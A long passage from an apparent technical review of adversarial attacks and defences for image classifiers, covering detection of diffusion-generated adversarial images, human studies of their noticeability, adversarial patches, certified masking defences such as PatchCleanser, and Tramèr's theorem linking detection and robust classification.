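where p(y | x) is the true probability that the image shows class y. The ratio is large when an image really shows a cat and the classifier is confident that it shows a dog. To compute it, the defender would need a better classifier than the one under attack. Checking whether the cat looks natural would not help, because it was drawn from natural cats.

Existing generators are imperfect, which leaves something to detect. Poursaeed and colleagues used another network to extract features from real and adversarial faces, then plotted them in two dimensions. Their own adversarial faces mixed with the real ones, while Song and colleagues' were more separate. The plot doesn't measure detection rates, but it suggests that better generators leave less to detect. The FID scores for AdvDiff also suggest that many of the differences from real images come from the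 generator, since its images already scored 12.3 before the attack.

A second classifier can substitute for the better one that the ideal detector needs. Song and colleagues made images to fool an MNIST network trained on attacked digits, kept those that people had labelled as intended, and gave them to an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The second network labelled 95.1% correctly, so a system that refused to answer whenever the two networks disagreed would have caught at least that share. The networks' accuracies on clean digits were 98.4% and 99.5%, so they would have disagreed on at most 2.1% of those. When the attack also added pixel noise of up to 0.3, the minimum share caught fell to 78.3%. These bounds are calculated from published accuracies, not measured by testing such a detector. They also assume that the attacker ignores the second network, whereas an adaptive attacker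 would search for images that fool both.

### Purifying the image and comparing

Dai and colleagues tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, which is intended to remove the attack too. They measured only whether the classifier was right afterwards, but a detector could compare the classifier's predictions before and after, as feature squeezing does.

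In their tests, AdvDiff fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8% of images without purification and 41.6% with it. Purification must therefore have corrected the labels of at least 58.2% of the images, and comparing the labels before and after would have flagged them. The same calculation gives minimums of 72.9% for AutoAttack and 24.3% for untargeted AdvDiff. The real rates could be higher, since the comparison would also flag images that changed from one wrong label to another. False alarms would be a problem, though. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) reports that the system with DiffPure mislabelled 15.4% of clean images.

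Another approach compares the images themselves. *DiffDefense* (2023) reconstructs each input with a diffusion model and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of attack. Its AUROC was between 0.99 and 1 for several perturbation attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) instead transforms clean and attacked images with a diffusion model, then trains a network to tell them apart.

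A synthesised image could evade the reconstruction test because it is too easy to reconstruct. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that diffusion models usually reconstruct diffusion-generated images more accurately than real photographs, and that the detector DIRE relies on this difference. A test that flags only large errors might therefore be less likely to flag an AdvDiff image than a photograph.

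### Detecting AI-generated images

DIRE belongs to a family of detectors that try to tell whether a generative model produced an image. They suit images synthesised from scratch better than most adversarial detectors do, but a detector with a high average score can still perform poorly at a usable false-positive rate. In *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022), the best existing detector had an average AUROC of 0.914 on ordinary diffusion images, yet it caught only 25.7% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. That detector was designed for GANs and predates detectors such as DIRE.

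Wang and colleagues tested detectors of this kind on five generator-based attacks. CNN-Detection had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.71, and most of the other detectors were also weak, with DIRE the exception. But these attacks started from natural images, so the results do not show how the detectors would do on images made entirely from noise.

Even a perfect detector of this kind could not distinguish attacks from harmless generated images. Suppose a website receives 10,000 images, of which 2,000 are harmless AI-generated pictures, ten are synthesised attacks and the rest are photographs. A detector that flags 90% of generated images and 1% of photographs would flag about 1,800 harmless generated pictures, 80 photographs and nine attacks. Fewer than one in 200 flagged images would be an attack. If the harmless generated pictures were replaced by photographs, the same detector would flag about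 100 photographs and nine attacks. It could therefore be useful for a service that accepts only camera images, such as identity photographs, but not for one where people routinely share generated pictures.

Jiang and colleagues found that L∞ perturbations of at most 8/255 reduced the accuracy of three reconstruction-based detectors, including DIRE, to nearly 0%. An attacker could add such a perturbation to a synthesised image, and the perturbation's size would then be measured against the unperturbed version of that image.

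## Whether people notice unrestricted adversarial images

An attacker who drops the limit on pixel changes loses the usual reason to expect that nobody will notice the changes. If a person also looks at the image, noticing them could be enough to stop the attack. The studies of synthesised digits asked people what each image showed. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, instead had 346 people rate whether images from six unrestricted attacks looked tampered with.

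### Defining and testing imperceptibility

Their definition has three conditions. The altered image must keep its true label, the model must misclassify it, and people must on average find the attack's images about as real as unaltered ones. Participants rated each image from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). If m_real and m_adv are the mean ratings of real and adversarial images, the third condition is

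|m_real − m_adv| ≤ 0.2.

The tolerance of 0.2 comes from the first three experiments. Fazlija and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 50 participants from each experiment, and a group's mean rating for real photographs differed from the overall mean by up to about 0.2.

A small or noisy study can miss a large difference between the two means, so the lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that the attack is imperceptible. An equivalence test instead assumes that the gap is larger than the tolerance unless the data rule that out. It combines two one-sided tests, one against a gap below −0.2 and one against a gap above 0.2. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between those limits.

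Suppose a study measures a gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.06. The interval is about −0.05 to 0.15, so the study has shown equivalence. With a standard error of 0.15, the interval is about −0.20 to 0.30, and the true gap could be too large for equivalence. Neither result differs significantly from zero, so both attacks would have counted as imperceptible under the simpler rule.

The third condition concerns an attack's average image, so an attack can fail it and still produce some images that people accept. A real attacker could submit only those images.

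### The images and the attacks

Each participant rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 images from a single attack, one at a time and in random order. The photographs came from a set of 2,966 ImageNet pictures, each showing one kind of object with no visible editing. The target classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to resist L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues chose photographs that this classifier labelled correctly with high confidence, which probably made them harder to attack than average.

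Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts a picture's hue and saturation but not its brightness. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) introduced cAdv, which recolours a picture using a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs. It tends to recolour regions that could plausibly have many colours, such as an umbrella, rather than those that could not, such as a road. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) describes an attack that draws on a library of realistic colour distributions.

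The other three also use diffusion models but start from a photograph. DiffAttack alters the photograph's compressed representation inside the model while preserving the scene's layout. ACA searches the images that the model can generate and often produces a new picture that only loosely resembles the original.

AdvPP comes from Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*. Like AdvDiff, it samples from a density with one factor that favours the wrong label, a. Its other factor favours images x′ that resemble the original x:

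p(x′ | x, a) ∝ p_vic(x′ | a) · p_dis(x′ | x).

If the second factor is proportional to exp(−c‖x′ − x‖₂²), taking logarithms turns it into a penalty of c times the squared L2 size of the change, which is an ordinary soft bound. AdvPP replaces this factor with a diffusion model fine-tuned on the photograph x. The penalty is then small for a change that gives a plausible variation of the photograph, however many pixels it affects.

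Zhang, Zhang and Wischik claim that their changes are hard for people to detect, and Bhattad and colleagues report that people found their images photorealistic.

### How noticeable the attacks were

| Attack | Attack success | Mean rating, real images | Mean rating, adversarial images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
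| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

None of the attacks was imperceptible. Even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the tolerance.

Fazlija and colleagues base this conclusion on the failure of all six equivalence tests. Relying on that alone would repeat the mistake they warn about, because failing to show that a gap is small does not show that it is large. But the p-value in the test against a gap above 0.2 was 1.000 for every attack, so a test in the opposite direction would firmly reject the claim that the gap is at most 0.2.

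More elaborate attacks were not always harder to notice. Participants rated SemAdv's images as more real than cAdv's, although Bhattad and colleagues had dismissed SemAdv's as easy for people to distinguish. SemAdv tended to add a subtle greyish tint, while cAdv left distinctive patches of colour.

AdvPP and ACA also made people less sure about real photographs, whose mean ratings fell to 0.59 and 0.72. A human reviewer who expects subtle attacks may therefore raise more false alarms. Participants in those two experiments took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19 in the others.

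These means can't be converted into detection rates. A mean of −0.5 could come from mild suspicion of every image, or from certainty that some were modified and others real. The ratings also don't show whether the images kept their labels, because participants judged only realism. This gap matters most for ACA, which often rendered the main object abstractly.

### Success and noticeability

The six attacks made 17,796 attempts, one on each photograph, and fooled the classifier with 6,924 images, or 39%. The less noticeable attacks tended to succeed less often. Natural Color Fool had the highest success rate and the lowest realism rating, while AdvPP had the lowest success rate and the highest rating. The rank correlation between success and noticeability is 0.83, where 1 means the two orders match exactly. It is 0.71 when noticeability is measured by the gap between real and adversarial images.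 With only six attacks, this is only suggestive, and a random order would reach 0.83 about 3% of the time.

Fazlija and colleagues write that success does not correlate with imperceptibility, but their figures point to a negative correlation. Within each attack, they did find almost no correlation (−0.16 to 0.08) between an image's rating and how many of four other classifiers it fooled. That is a separate question, because it compares images from the same attack and measures success against classifiers the attack had not targeted.

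A seventh experiment, on GA-DMI-FSA, fits the pattern across attacks. This attack develops its images against other classifiers and is meant to stop at the smallest change that works. Its images received a mean rating of −0.52, the same as AdvPP's, but only 3.6% of its attempts fooled the target. GA-DMI-FSA also failed the equivalence test.

AdvPP's advantage may be partly due to which images people rated. They saw only successful attacks, and AdvPP's 241 successes may have come from photographs that needed little change. AdvPP would probably have to make larger changes to succeed on the rest. Each attack ran at only one setting, so the experiments do not show how noticeability changes as a single attack gets stronger.

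### GPT-4o as an automatic screen

Fazlija and colleagues also gave the images to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures and text, with similar instructions. If a negative rating counts as a flag, GPT-4o works as a detector, and the results show how often each attack succeeded undetected.

| Attack | Attack success | Successful images flagged | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | 89.1% | 1.5% |
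| cAdv | 30.8% | 90.2% | 3.0% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | 94.7% | 4.9% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 88.7% | 5.1% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 29.5% | 5.7% |
| ACA | 42.8% | 61.4% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o reliably detected four of the six attacks, with a false-positive rate of at most 4.2%. It missed most AdvPP images, rating the attack 0.50 on average, which is on the "real" side of the scale. Participants had rated the same attack at −0.52.

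AdvPP's images were the hardest for people to flag, but ACA fooled the classifier undetected nearly three times as often because its overall success rate was much higher. Natural Color Fool fooled the classifier eleven times as often as AdvPP, but did so undetected slightly less often.

Rating all 2,966 photographs this way cost about $5, compared with about £215 for a human study of one attack. GPT-4o is now old, so a current model might catch more. But none of the attacks was designed to evade GPT-4o, and an adaptive attacker might be able to.

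### Image-quality metrics

The tests of AdvDiff, VENOM and ScoreAdv relied on automatic scores to judge image quality. In SCOOTER, such scores poorly predicted what people noticed. A combined ranking over eight metrics placed Natural Color Fool first and AdvPP and ACA last, nearly the reverse of the human ranking.

One reason may be the number of images in each set. The Fréchet distance, the calculation behind FID, tends to be larger for smaller sets, even when the images are equally good. Natural Color Fool had about 2,700 successful images and a distance of 147, while AdvPP had 241 and a distance of 1,865. Some of that difference in distance probably comes from how often each attack succeeded.

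Fazlija and colleagues avoided this problem by testing 15 metrics that compare each altered image with its original. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, matched human ratings most consistently. Its correlation with them was 0.46 for SemAdv but below 0.3 for every other attack, and slightly negative for cAdv.

One of the 15, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on a perturbation's L2 size and the number of values in the image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it is

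PSNR = −10 log₁₀(‖δ‖₂² / n).

For Natural Color Fool, L2 size was the best of the 15 metrics, yet its correlation with human ratings was only 0.15. For AdvPP, no metric, including L2 size, had a correlation above 0.10. Most images had only a few raters, which makes the ratings noisy and lowers these correlations, but each AdvPP image had about ten. Within a single unrestricted attack, then, perturbation size is a poor predictor of which images people will find suspicious.

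*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about small changes. In its behavioural experiment, no pixel norm, including L2 and L∞, matched human perception. The closest was L3, which attacks rarely use.

### How far the result applies

The robust classifier probably made the attacks more visible, since smaller changes might be enough to fool an ordinary one. Fazlija and colleagues observe that the colour changes were more prominent than in the sample images published by the attacks' inventors. They suggest that either the inventors picked flattering samples or the classifier's robustness explains the difference. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) also notes that visible artefacts appear when attacks target robust networks.

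Fazlija and colleagues argue that their choice of classifier does not explain the result, because images that fooled more of the other classifiers were not consistently more or less noticeable. But every image in that comparison came from an attack on the robust classifier, so the comparison doesn't show how noticeable images made to fool an ordinary classifier would be.

Participants also had unusually good reason to be suspicious. The study's public title was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and participants were warned about odd colours and unnaturally sharp edges. They had to pick out the edited picture in at least five of six practice pairs to take part, and correct ratings were rewarded on a leaderboard. Someone scrolling past an image, or a moderator who sees one attack among thousands of genuine pictures, would probably notice less.

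### People and bounded perturbations

SCOOTER has no norm-bounded attack as a control, so it cannot show that removing the bound makes an attack more noticeable. Three other studies measured how often people notice bounded perturbations.

Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people examples of weak and strong perturbations, then 50 pictures of birds each. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tests noise meant to stop image generators from learning to imitate a person. Its volunteers tried to pick the altered photograph from a pair, so guessing would be right half the time. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that accept pictures and text. Participants in its study labelled 25 clean and 25 attacked images.

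| Images | Spotted at 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Over half | Over 80% | Not tested |
| Faces, in pairs | 35% | 61% | 88% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Not tested | 27% | 42% |

Within each study, people spotted larger perturbations more often. How often they noticed perturbations at the customary budget of 8/255 varied widely between studies, partly because the tasks differed. In the bird study, four of every five pictures were altered, and participants saw several versions of the same photograph, which probably made the changes easier to spot.

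Even bounded perturbations are therefore often visible to people looking for them, and SCOOTER's six attacks may be no more visible. Song and colleagues compared both kinds, and people picked out synthesised images less often than images with enlarged PGD perturbations.

The arrangement of a bounded perturbation affects how easily people, as well as machines, can detect it. In a second test of M-Attack-V2, ten participants each saw ten images from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255, and had to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each version of M-Attack. Because every image was adversarial and participants had to choose exactly half, these percentages rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would notice each one.

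## Adversarial patches, unlimited in strength but confined in area

The attacks in SCOOTER altered a whole picture. An adversarial patch completely replaces one small part of the picture and leaves the rest alone, such as a sticker on a road sign. The patch need not be subtle. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) argued in *Adversarial Patch* that many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that people who notice a strange sticker may take it for art.

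"Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017) optimised a single patch over many pictures, positions, sizes and angles so that it would work in new scenes. VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. Inserting a picture of a real toaster worked much less well. The paper's explanation is that a classifier must give one label to a scene that may contain several things, so it learns to label the most prominent one, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object.

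### Area as the budget

A patched image has the form

x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z,

where P is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and z is any image at all. The defender assumes a limit on the shape and area of the patch, usually a square, but not on its position or contents.

Norms describe a patch attacker badly. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a 32 × 32 patch covers 2% of the pixels and holds 3,072 values, as many as a whole CIFAR-10 image. On a scale of 0 to 1, each value can change by up to 1, so the perturbation's L∞ size can reach the maximum of 1 and its L2 size can reach 55.4. An L∞ limit that allowed every such patch would also allow every other image. An L2 limit of 55.4 would let an attacker shift every value in the image by 36 levels out of 255, more than four times the customary limit on each value.

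A patch's area acts as its budget. In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) tried patches at every position on MNIST digits, with one of the classifier's least likely labels as the target. A 4 × 4 patch succeeded on 19% of digits, a 6 × 6 patch on 45% and an 8 × 8 patch on 80%. Every small square fits inside a larger one, so by the earlier argument about budgets, extra area cannot hurt the best attacker.

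### Looking for traces of a patch

A patch has to outweigh the rest of the picture from a small area, which gives a defender something to look for. The pixels that most influence the prediction may be packed unusually close together, and the patch may contain much more fine detail than its surroundings.

The detector has to measure small regions of the image, though. Corbino's gradient energy is summed over the whole image, so a patch covering 2% of the image would need about 50 times the average energy per pixel to double the total.

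McCoyd and colleagues describe two early defences that relied on such traces. Hayes searched a saliency map, which shows how much each pixel affects the prediction, for unusually dense regions and filled them in from the surrounding picture. Naseer and colleagues smoothed away fine detail. Both defences try to remove the patch instead of raising an alarm, but they depend on the same signals as a detector would. Chiang and colleagues later broke both with adaptive attacks. McCoyd and colleagues point out that Hayes's method fails against any patch that its rule for finding suspicious regions misses, and an attacker need not make a patch that the rule will find.

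An attacker can also make the patch look ordinary. Brown and colleagues trained one to resemble a tie-dye peace sign, and it kept much of its effectiveness. Later work used generative models to attack object detectors, networks that find and label the objects in a scene. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) made patches with a GAN and argued that they are less conspicuous because they resemble the images that these detectors normally process.

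*Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) used a diffusion model and asked people whether the results looked natural.

| Patch or image | Votes for "natural" |
|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 2.63% |
| Hu and colleagues | 14.03% |
| Diffusion model | 69.29% |
| Real images | 99.99% |

The same paper reports that the diffusion patches were more effective than the earlier approach against every object detector it tested. Requiring a patch to look natural rules out some options, but a good generator can evidently make up for that when compared with a weaker method. Measuring how much this requirement weakens an attack would take running the same method with and without it, which these experiments did not do. People might also notice a patch in a real scene even if it was voted "natural".

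### Masks that must hide the patch

Certified detection doesn't depend on what the patch looks like. The defender covers part of the image with a blank mask, classifies what remains, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. The positions have to be close enough together that the mask hides the whole patch in at least one of them, wherever the patch is.

In an image of 6 × 6 pixels, nine positions of a 3 × 3 mask are enough to cover every possible patch of at most 2 × 2 pixels. The mask can cover rows 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6, and the same ranges of columns. Any two neighbouring rows lie within at least one of these ranges, and so do any two neighbouring columns.

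Suppose the classifier labels the clean picture "cat", with or without any of the masks. An attacker then places a patch on rows 3–4 and columns 5–6, and the label of the full picture becomes "truck". The nine masked copies might come out like this:

| Mask covers | Columns 1–3 | Columns 3–5 | Columns 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1–3 | truck | truck | truck |
| Rows 3–5 | truck | truck | **cat** |
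| Rows 4–6 | truck | truck | truck |

Only the mask on rows 3–5 and columns 4–6 hides the entire patch. With this mask applied, the attacked picture is identical to the clean one, so the label must be "cat". The detector raises an alarm because this label differs from the full picture's label.

The attacker may be able to control the other eight labels but not this one. All nine must match the label of the full picture to avoid an alarm, and they can match only if that label is "cat", which is correct.

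Let x ⊙ M be the image with mask M applied, and suppose that f(x ⊙ M) = f(x) = y for every mask M. For any patched version x′, some mask M* hides the patch, so x′ ⊙ M* = x ⊙ M* and f(x′ ⊙ M*) = y. If f(x′) ≠ y, the two labels differ and the detector raises an alarm. The proof doesn't depend on the values inside the patch, so it holds even for an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the system and for a patch that looks natural.

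Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. If it is 74%, even the best attacker can succeed undetected on at most 26% of test images, and possibly fewer, because an image without a proof may still be safe.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) shows that masks m pixels wide, placed s pixels apart, cover every patch up to m − s + 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, six positions along each side require masks 64 pixels wide. That makes 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image. Masks no larger than the patch would hide only 2%, but the defender would need 37,249 of them.

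### False alarms

Clean pictures can raise alarms too. If the mask over the cat's face changes the label to "dog", the predictions disagree without any attack.

The detector of McCoyd and colleagues tolerates some disagreement among predictions. It uses masks two pixels wider than the largest patch and moves them one pixel at a time, so wherever the patch is, every mask in some 3 × 3 block of neighbouring positions hides it completely. In the simplest version, the detector raises an alarm only when all nine predictions in one block agree on a label and all nine in another block agree on a different label, so a few scattered errors on a clean image don't trigger it. The full version drops the lowest of a block's nine confidence values for a label and requires the average of the rest to reach a threshold. Raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms but leaves more blocks where no label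 reaches it, and a patch under such a block could go undetected.

The table shows this trade-off for 5 × 5 patches. An image counts toward clean accuracy only if it receives the right label and triggers no alarm.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| MNIST | 99.4% | 64.2% |
| MNIST | 99.0% | 75.8% |
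| MNIST | 95.1% | 94.9% |

Without the detector, the CIFAR-10 classifier labeled 92.5% of clean images correctly. Fewer than half of the images had a guarantee when almost all of that accuracy was kept, and extending the guarantee to 77.6% of them lowered accuracy by nearly 14 percentage points. The trade-off was much milder on MNIST, where the classifier seldom errs and masking part of a digit evidently changes the label less often.

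### Recovering the correct label

An alarm leaves the system without an answer, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can trigger alarms. Xiang and colleagues observe that this may be unacceptable in a self-driving car with no human driver to take over. Their defence, PatchCleanser, always returns a label.

A majority vote over the nine masked copies of the cat would return "truck". PatchCleanser instead takes each copy whose label disagrees with the majority and applies every mask in turn on top of the first. In the copy labelled "cat", the first mask already hides the patch, so a second mask leaves the label unchanged and PatchCleanser accepts it. If another copy were labelled "fox" because its mask hid only part of the patch, one of the second masks would hide the whole patch and change the label to "cat". PatchCleanser would then discard "fox" because the labels disagreed.

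The proof requires the clean picture to keep its correct label under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. This is stricter than requiring agreement under single masks, since any picture that meets it also keeps its label under each mask alone.

Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 62.1%. When Xiang and colleagues gave the Minority Reports detector the same masks, it reached up to 74.3%. But when they set the detector so that its clean accuracy was about 84%, like PatchCleanser's, both had a certified accuracy of about 60%. To avoid false alarms, the detector had to ignore some disagreement among its predictions on clean images, which can also let a patch go undetected. Much of the detector's advantage in this comparison therefore came from rejecting more clean images.

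*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) combines PatchCleanser with a second defence that classifies many small pieces of the image and takes a vote. If a patch can touch at most two pieces, it can switch at most two votes from the correct label to another, so a lead of more than four votes is safe. CrossCert returns PatchCleanser's label. It raises an alarm if the two defences disagree, or if PatchCleanser fell back on the majority label because no second round was conclusive.

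For 39.5% of ImageNet images, CrossCert guarantees a correct label and no alarm under any patch covering 2% of the image. An attacker therefore cannot disrupt the system by triggering alarms on those images, an attack that ordinary certified detection does not prevent.

In a later paper, *MRCert*, the same team (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, alongside its own new defence. The table compares results for a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture.

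| Defence | Guarantee | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViP | Detection | 82.8% | 74.0% | *CrossCert* |
| PatchCensor | Detection | 81.8% | 66.2% | *CrossCert* |
| CrossCert | Detection | 81.8% | 63.2% | *CrossCert* |
| CrossCert | Recovery | 81.8% | 57.8% | *CrossCert* |
| PatchCleanser | Recovery | 83.9% | 62.1% | *PatchCleanser* |
| PatchCURE | Recovery | 81.4% | 53.4% | *MRCert* |
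| MRCert | Recovery | 81.3% | 39.5% | *MRCert* |

The two CrossCert rows give the cleanest comparison because they come from the same system on the same images. Detection covers about five percentage points more than recovery. Other differences in the table partly reflect how each team trained its classifiers. For example, CrossCert's recovery figure comes from PatchCleanser's guarantee, applied to differently trained classifiers.

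The clean accuracies of ViP and PatchCensor ignore alarms, so they overstate how well these detectors handle clean images. Both detectors certify an image when all its masked predictions agree and raise an alarm otherwise. The gap between clean and certified accuracy is therefore the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly but the detector flags. That share is at least 8.8% of all clean images for ViP and 15.6% for PatchCensor, well above the 5% false-positive rate common in tests of uncertified detectors.

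*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes the need for agreement as a theoretical limitation of earlier detectors and presents HiCert, which aims to certify images that do not meet this requirement.

### A guarantee for the image that arrives

These percentages are for clean test images with known labels. A deployed system may receive images that already contain a patch, and the usual recovery certificate is unavailable for those images.

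If PatchCleanser's proof holds for a clean picture, PatchCleanser will recover the correct label even when a patch changes the classifier's label for the full picture. But the defender cannot prove that label correct by running the certification test on the patched picture. The test must fail because masking the patch gives a different label from the one the classifier gives the full picture.

MRCert applies up to four masks at a time, so it can account for both a patch that is already present and another that an attacker might add. It was tested on 500 ImageNet pictures patched with a real attack. With 32 × 32 patches, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 24.8% of the pictures that the undefended classifier got wrong, while PatchCURE could certify none. Over all the patched pictures, however, PatchCURE labelled 62.2% correctly and MRCert 49.0%. A user would therefore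 prefer PatchCURE unless they need to know which answers to trust.

### What the guarantee assumes

A guarantee needs some limit on the attacker, but not necessarily on how much any pixel changes. Masking proofs hold for pixel changes of any size and depend only on where those changes can be.

They weaken as the patch grows, just as norm certificates weaken with a larger ε. The table gives PatchCleanser's results on ImageNet.

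| Largest patch | Share of the picture | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 1% | 66.4% |
| Square | 2% | 62.1% |
| Square | 3% | 59.0% |
| 64 × 64 | 8% | 46.1% |
| 112 × 112 | 25% | 20.5% |

At 192 × 192, the masks hid nearly all of each image, so accuracy fell to 0.1% even on clean images, no better than guessing among 1,000 labels.

The defender has to assume a patch size in advance. Overestimating it lowers the certified accuracy somewhat, while underestimating it voids the guarantee, because no mask may then cover the whole patch. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls it impractical to require the patch's shape and size, and its method avoids the requirement by not using masks.

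A limit on area alone is also not enough, because PatchCleanser's proof relies on the changes being together in one place. On 500 ImageNet pictures, PatchCleanser certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the picture but 49.8% against any rectangle up to that area. It certified 63.2% against a single 2% square and 45.8% against two 1% squares, although both attackers control the same number of pixels. If an attacker could change one pixel in every 10 × 10 block, the changes would cover only 1% of the area, but no mask could hide them all without covering most of the picture.

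Patch size does not behave like a distance. If two images each differ from a third by one small patch, and the patches are in opposite corners, a single square containing all the differences between those two images would cover the whole picture. Tramèr's theorem, which converts detection at one distance into classification at half that distance, therefore does not apply to patches.

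## Why detection at one distance equals classification at half of it

If computing time doesn't matter, a system that may refuse to answer can withstand perturbations, measured in L2 or L∞, at most twice as large as those withstood by a system that must always answer.

Tramèr introduces this result with two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A always answers, and its inventors claim that it labels 90% of images correctly under every perturbation up to an L∞ size of 4/255. Defence B may refuse to answer, and its inventors claim 90% at 8/255. When he wrote, the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at 4/255, so other researchers would have doubted A at once. They would have found B more plausible, because most of them considered detection easier than classification. Tramèr proves that the two claims are equivalent, apart from computing time.

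### The theorem and its proof

A classifier's robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs that it labels correctly under every perturbation within ε. For a system that can refuse, the equivalent measure is robust accuracy with detection, the share of inputs that the system labels correctly when clean and, under every perturbation within ε, either labels correctly or refuses. Refusing a clean input counts as an error, so a system can't score well by refusing everything.

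Suppose a detector has a robust accuracy with detection of 90% at ε. The theorem turns it into a classifier that never refuses and has a robust accuracy of at least 90% at ε/2. The new classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on clean inputs. It handles a submitted input x′ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts. Call this input z and return its label.
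3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose an input x with true label y counts towards the detector's 90%, and an attacker moves it to x′, at most ε/2 away. If the detector labels x′, the label must be y, because x′ is within ε of x.

If the detector refuses x′, the search is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input z first, but

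d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

where d is the distance between two inputs. The first step is the triangle inequality, which holds because going from x to z by way of x′ can't be shorter than going directly. So z is also within ε of x, where the detector either answers y or refuses. It accepted z, so the label is y.

The construction is hard to run because the classifier may have to search a huge number of images. For a CIFAR-10 detector with ε = 8/255, it has to search within 4/255 of the input, where each of the 3,072 values can typically take nine levels. That allows up to 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient-based search would be faster but could miss the inputs that the detector accepts. However, the construction uses the finished detector, so it needs no further training or data and adds work only when an input arrives.

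### The converse

We can also turn a robust classifier into a detector. Let f be a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at ε/2. Given an input x′, the detector computes f(x′), then searches within ε/2 of x′ for any input that f labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x′; otherwise it returns f(x′). The detector's robust accuracy with detection is at least 90% at ε.

If f is robust at ε/2 on an input x, it gives the correct label to everything within ε/2 of x, so the detector accepts x and labels it correctly. Now suppose an attacker finds an x′ within ε of x that the detector accepts with a wrong label. Then f must give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x′. But the point halfway between x and x′ is within ε/2 of both, so f would have to give it two different labels, which means no such x′ can exist.

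Tramèr states the converse for any metric, but this proof needs a point halfway between the two images. In L2 and L∞, their average is always such a point. If distance is the number of changed pixels, nothing lies halfway between an image and a copy with one pixel changed. When ε is one pixel, ε/2 allows no change, so the detector would never find a differently labelled neighbour and would never refuse. The converse fails in that case, although the original theorem still holds.

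In the straight-boundary example, the clean input lies 1.0 from the boundary, so the classifier alone classifies it correctly after any perturbation shorter than that. For ε = 1.2, the converse detector rejects everything within 0.6 of the boundary. It accepts the clean input and catches every attack on it, since no attack can move it more than 0.2 past the boundary. The table shows the results for the same input at other budgets.

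| Budget ε | Width refused on each side | Deepest attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Accepts the clean input and catches every attack |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Accepts the clean input and catches every attack |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | Accepts the clean input and catches every attack |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Refuses the clean input and misses the deepest attacks |

The detector works for any budget below 2.0, which is twice what the classifier can withstand alone.

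However, the detector rejects clean inputs close to the boundary. It accepts a correctly labelled clean input only if the classifier is robust at that input, so its accuracy on clean inputs drops to the classifier's robust accuracy. The original theorem does not involve this loss of accuracy.

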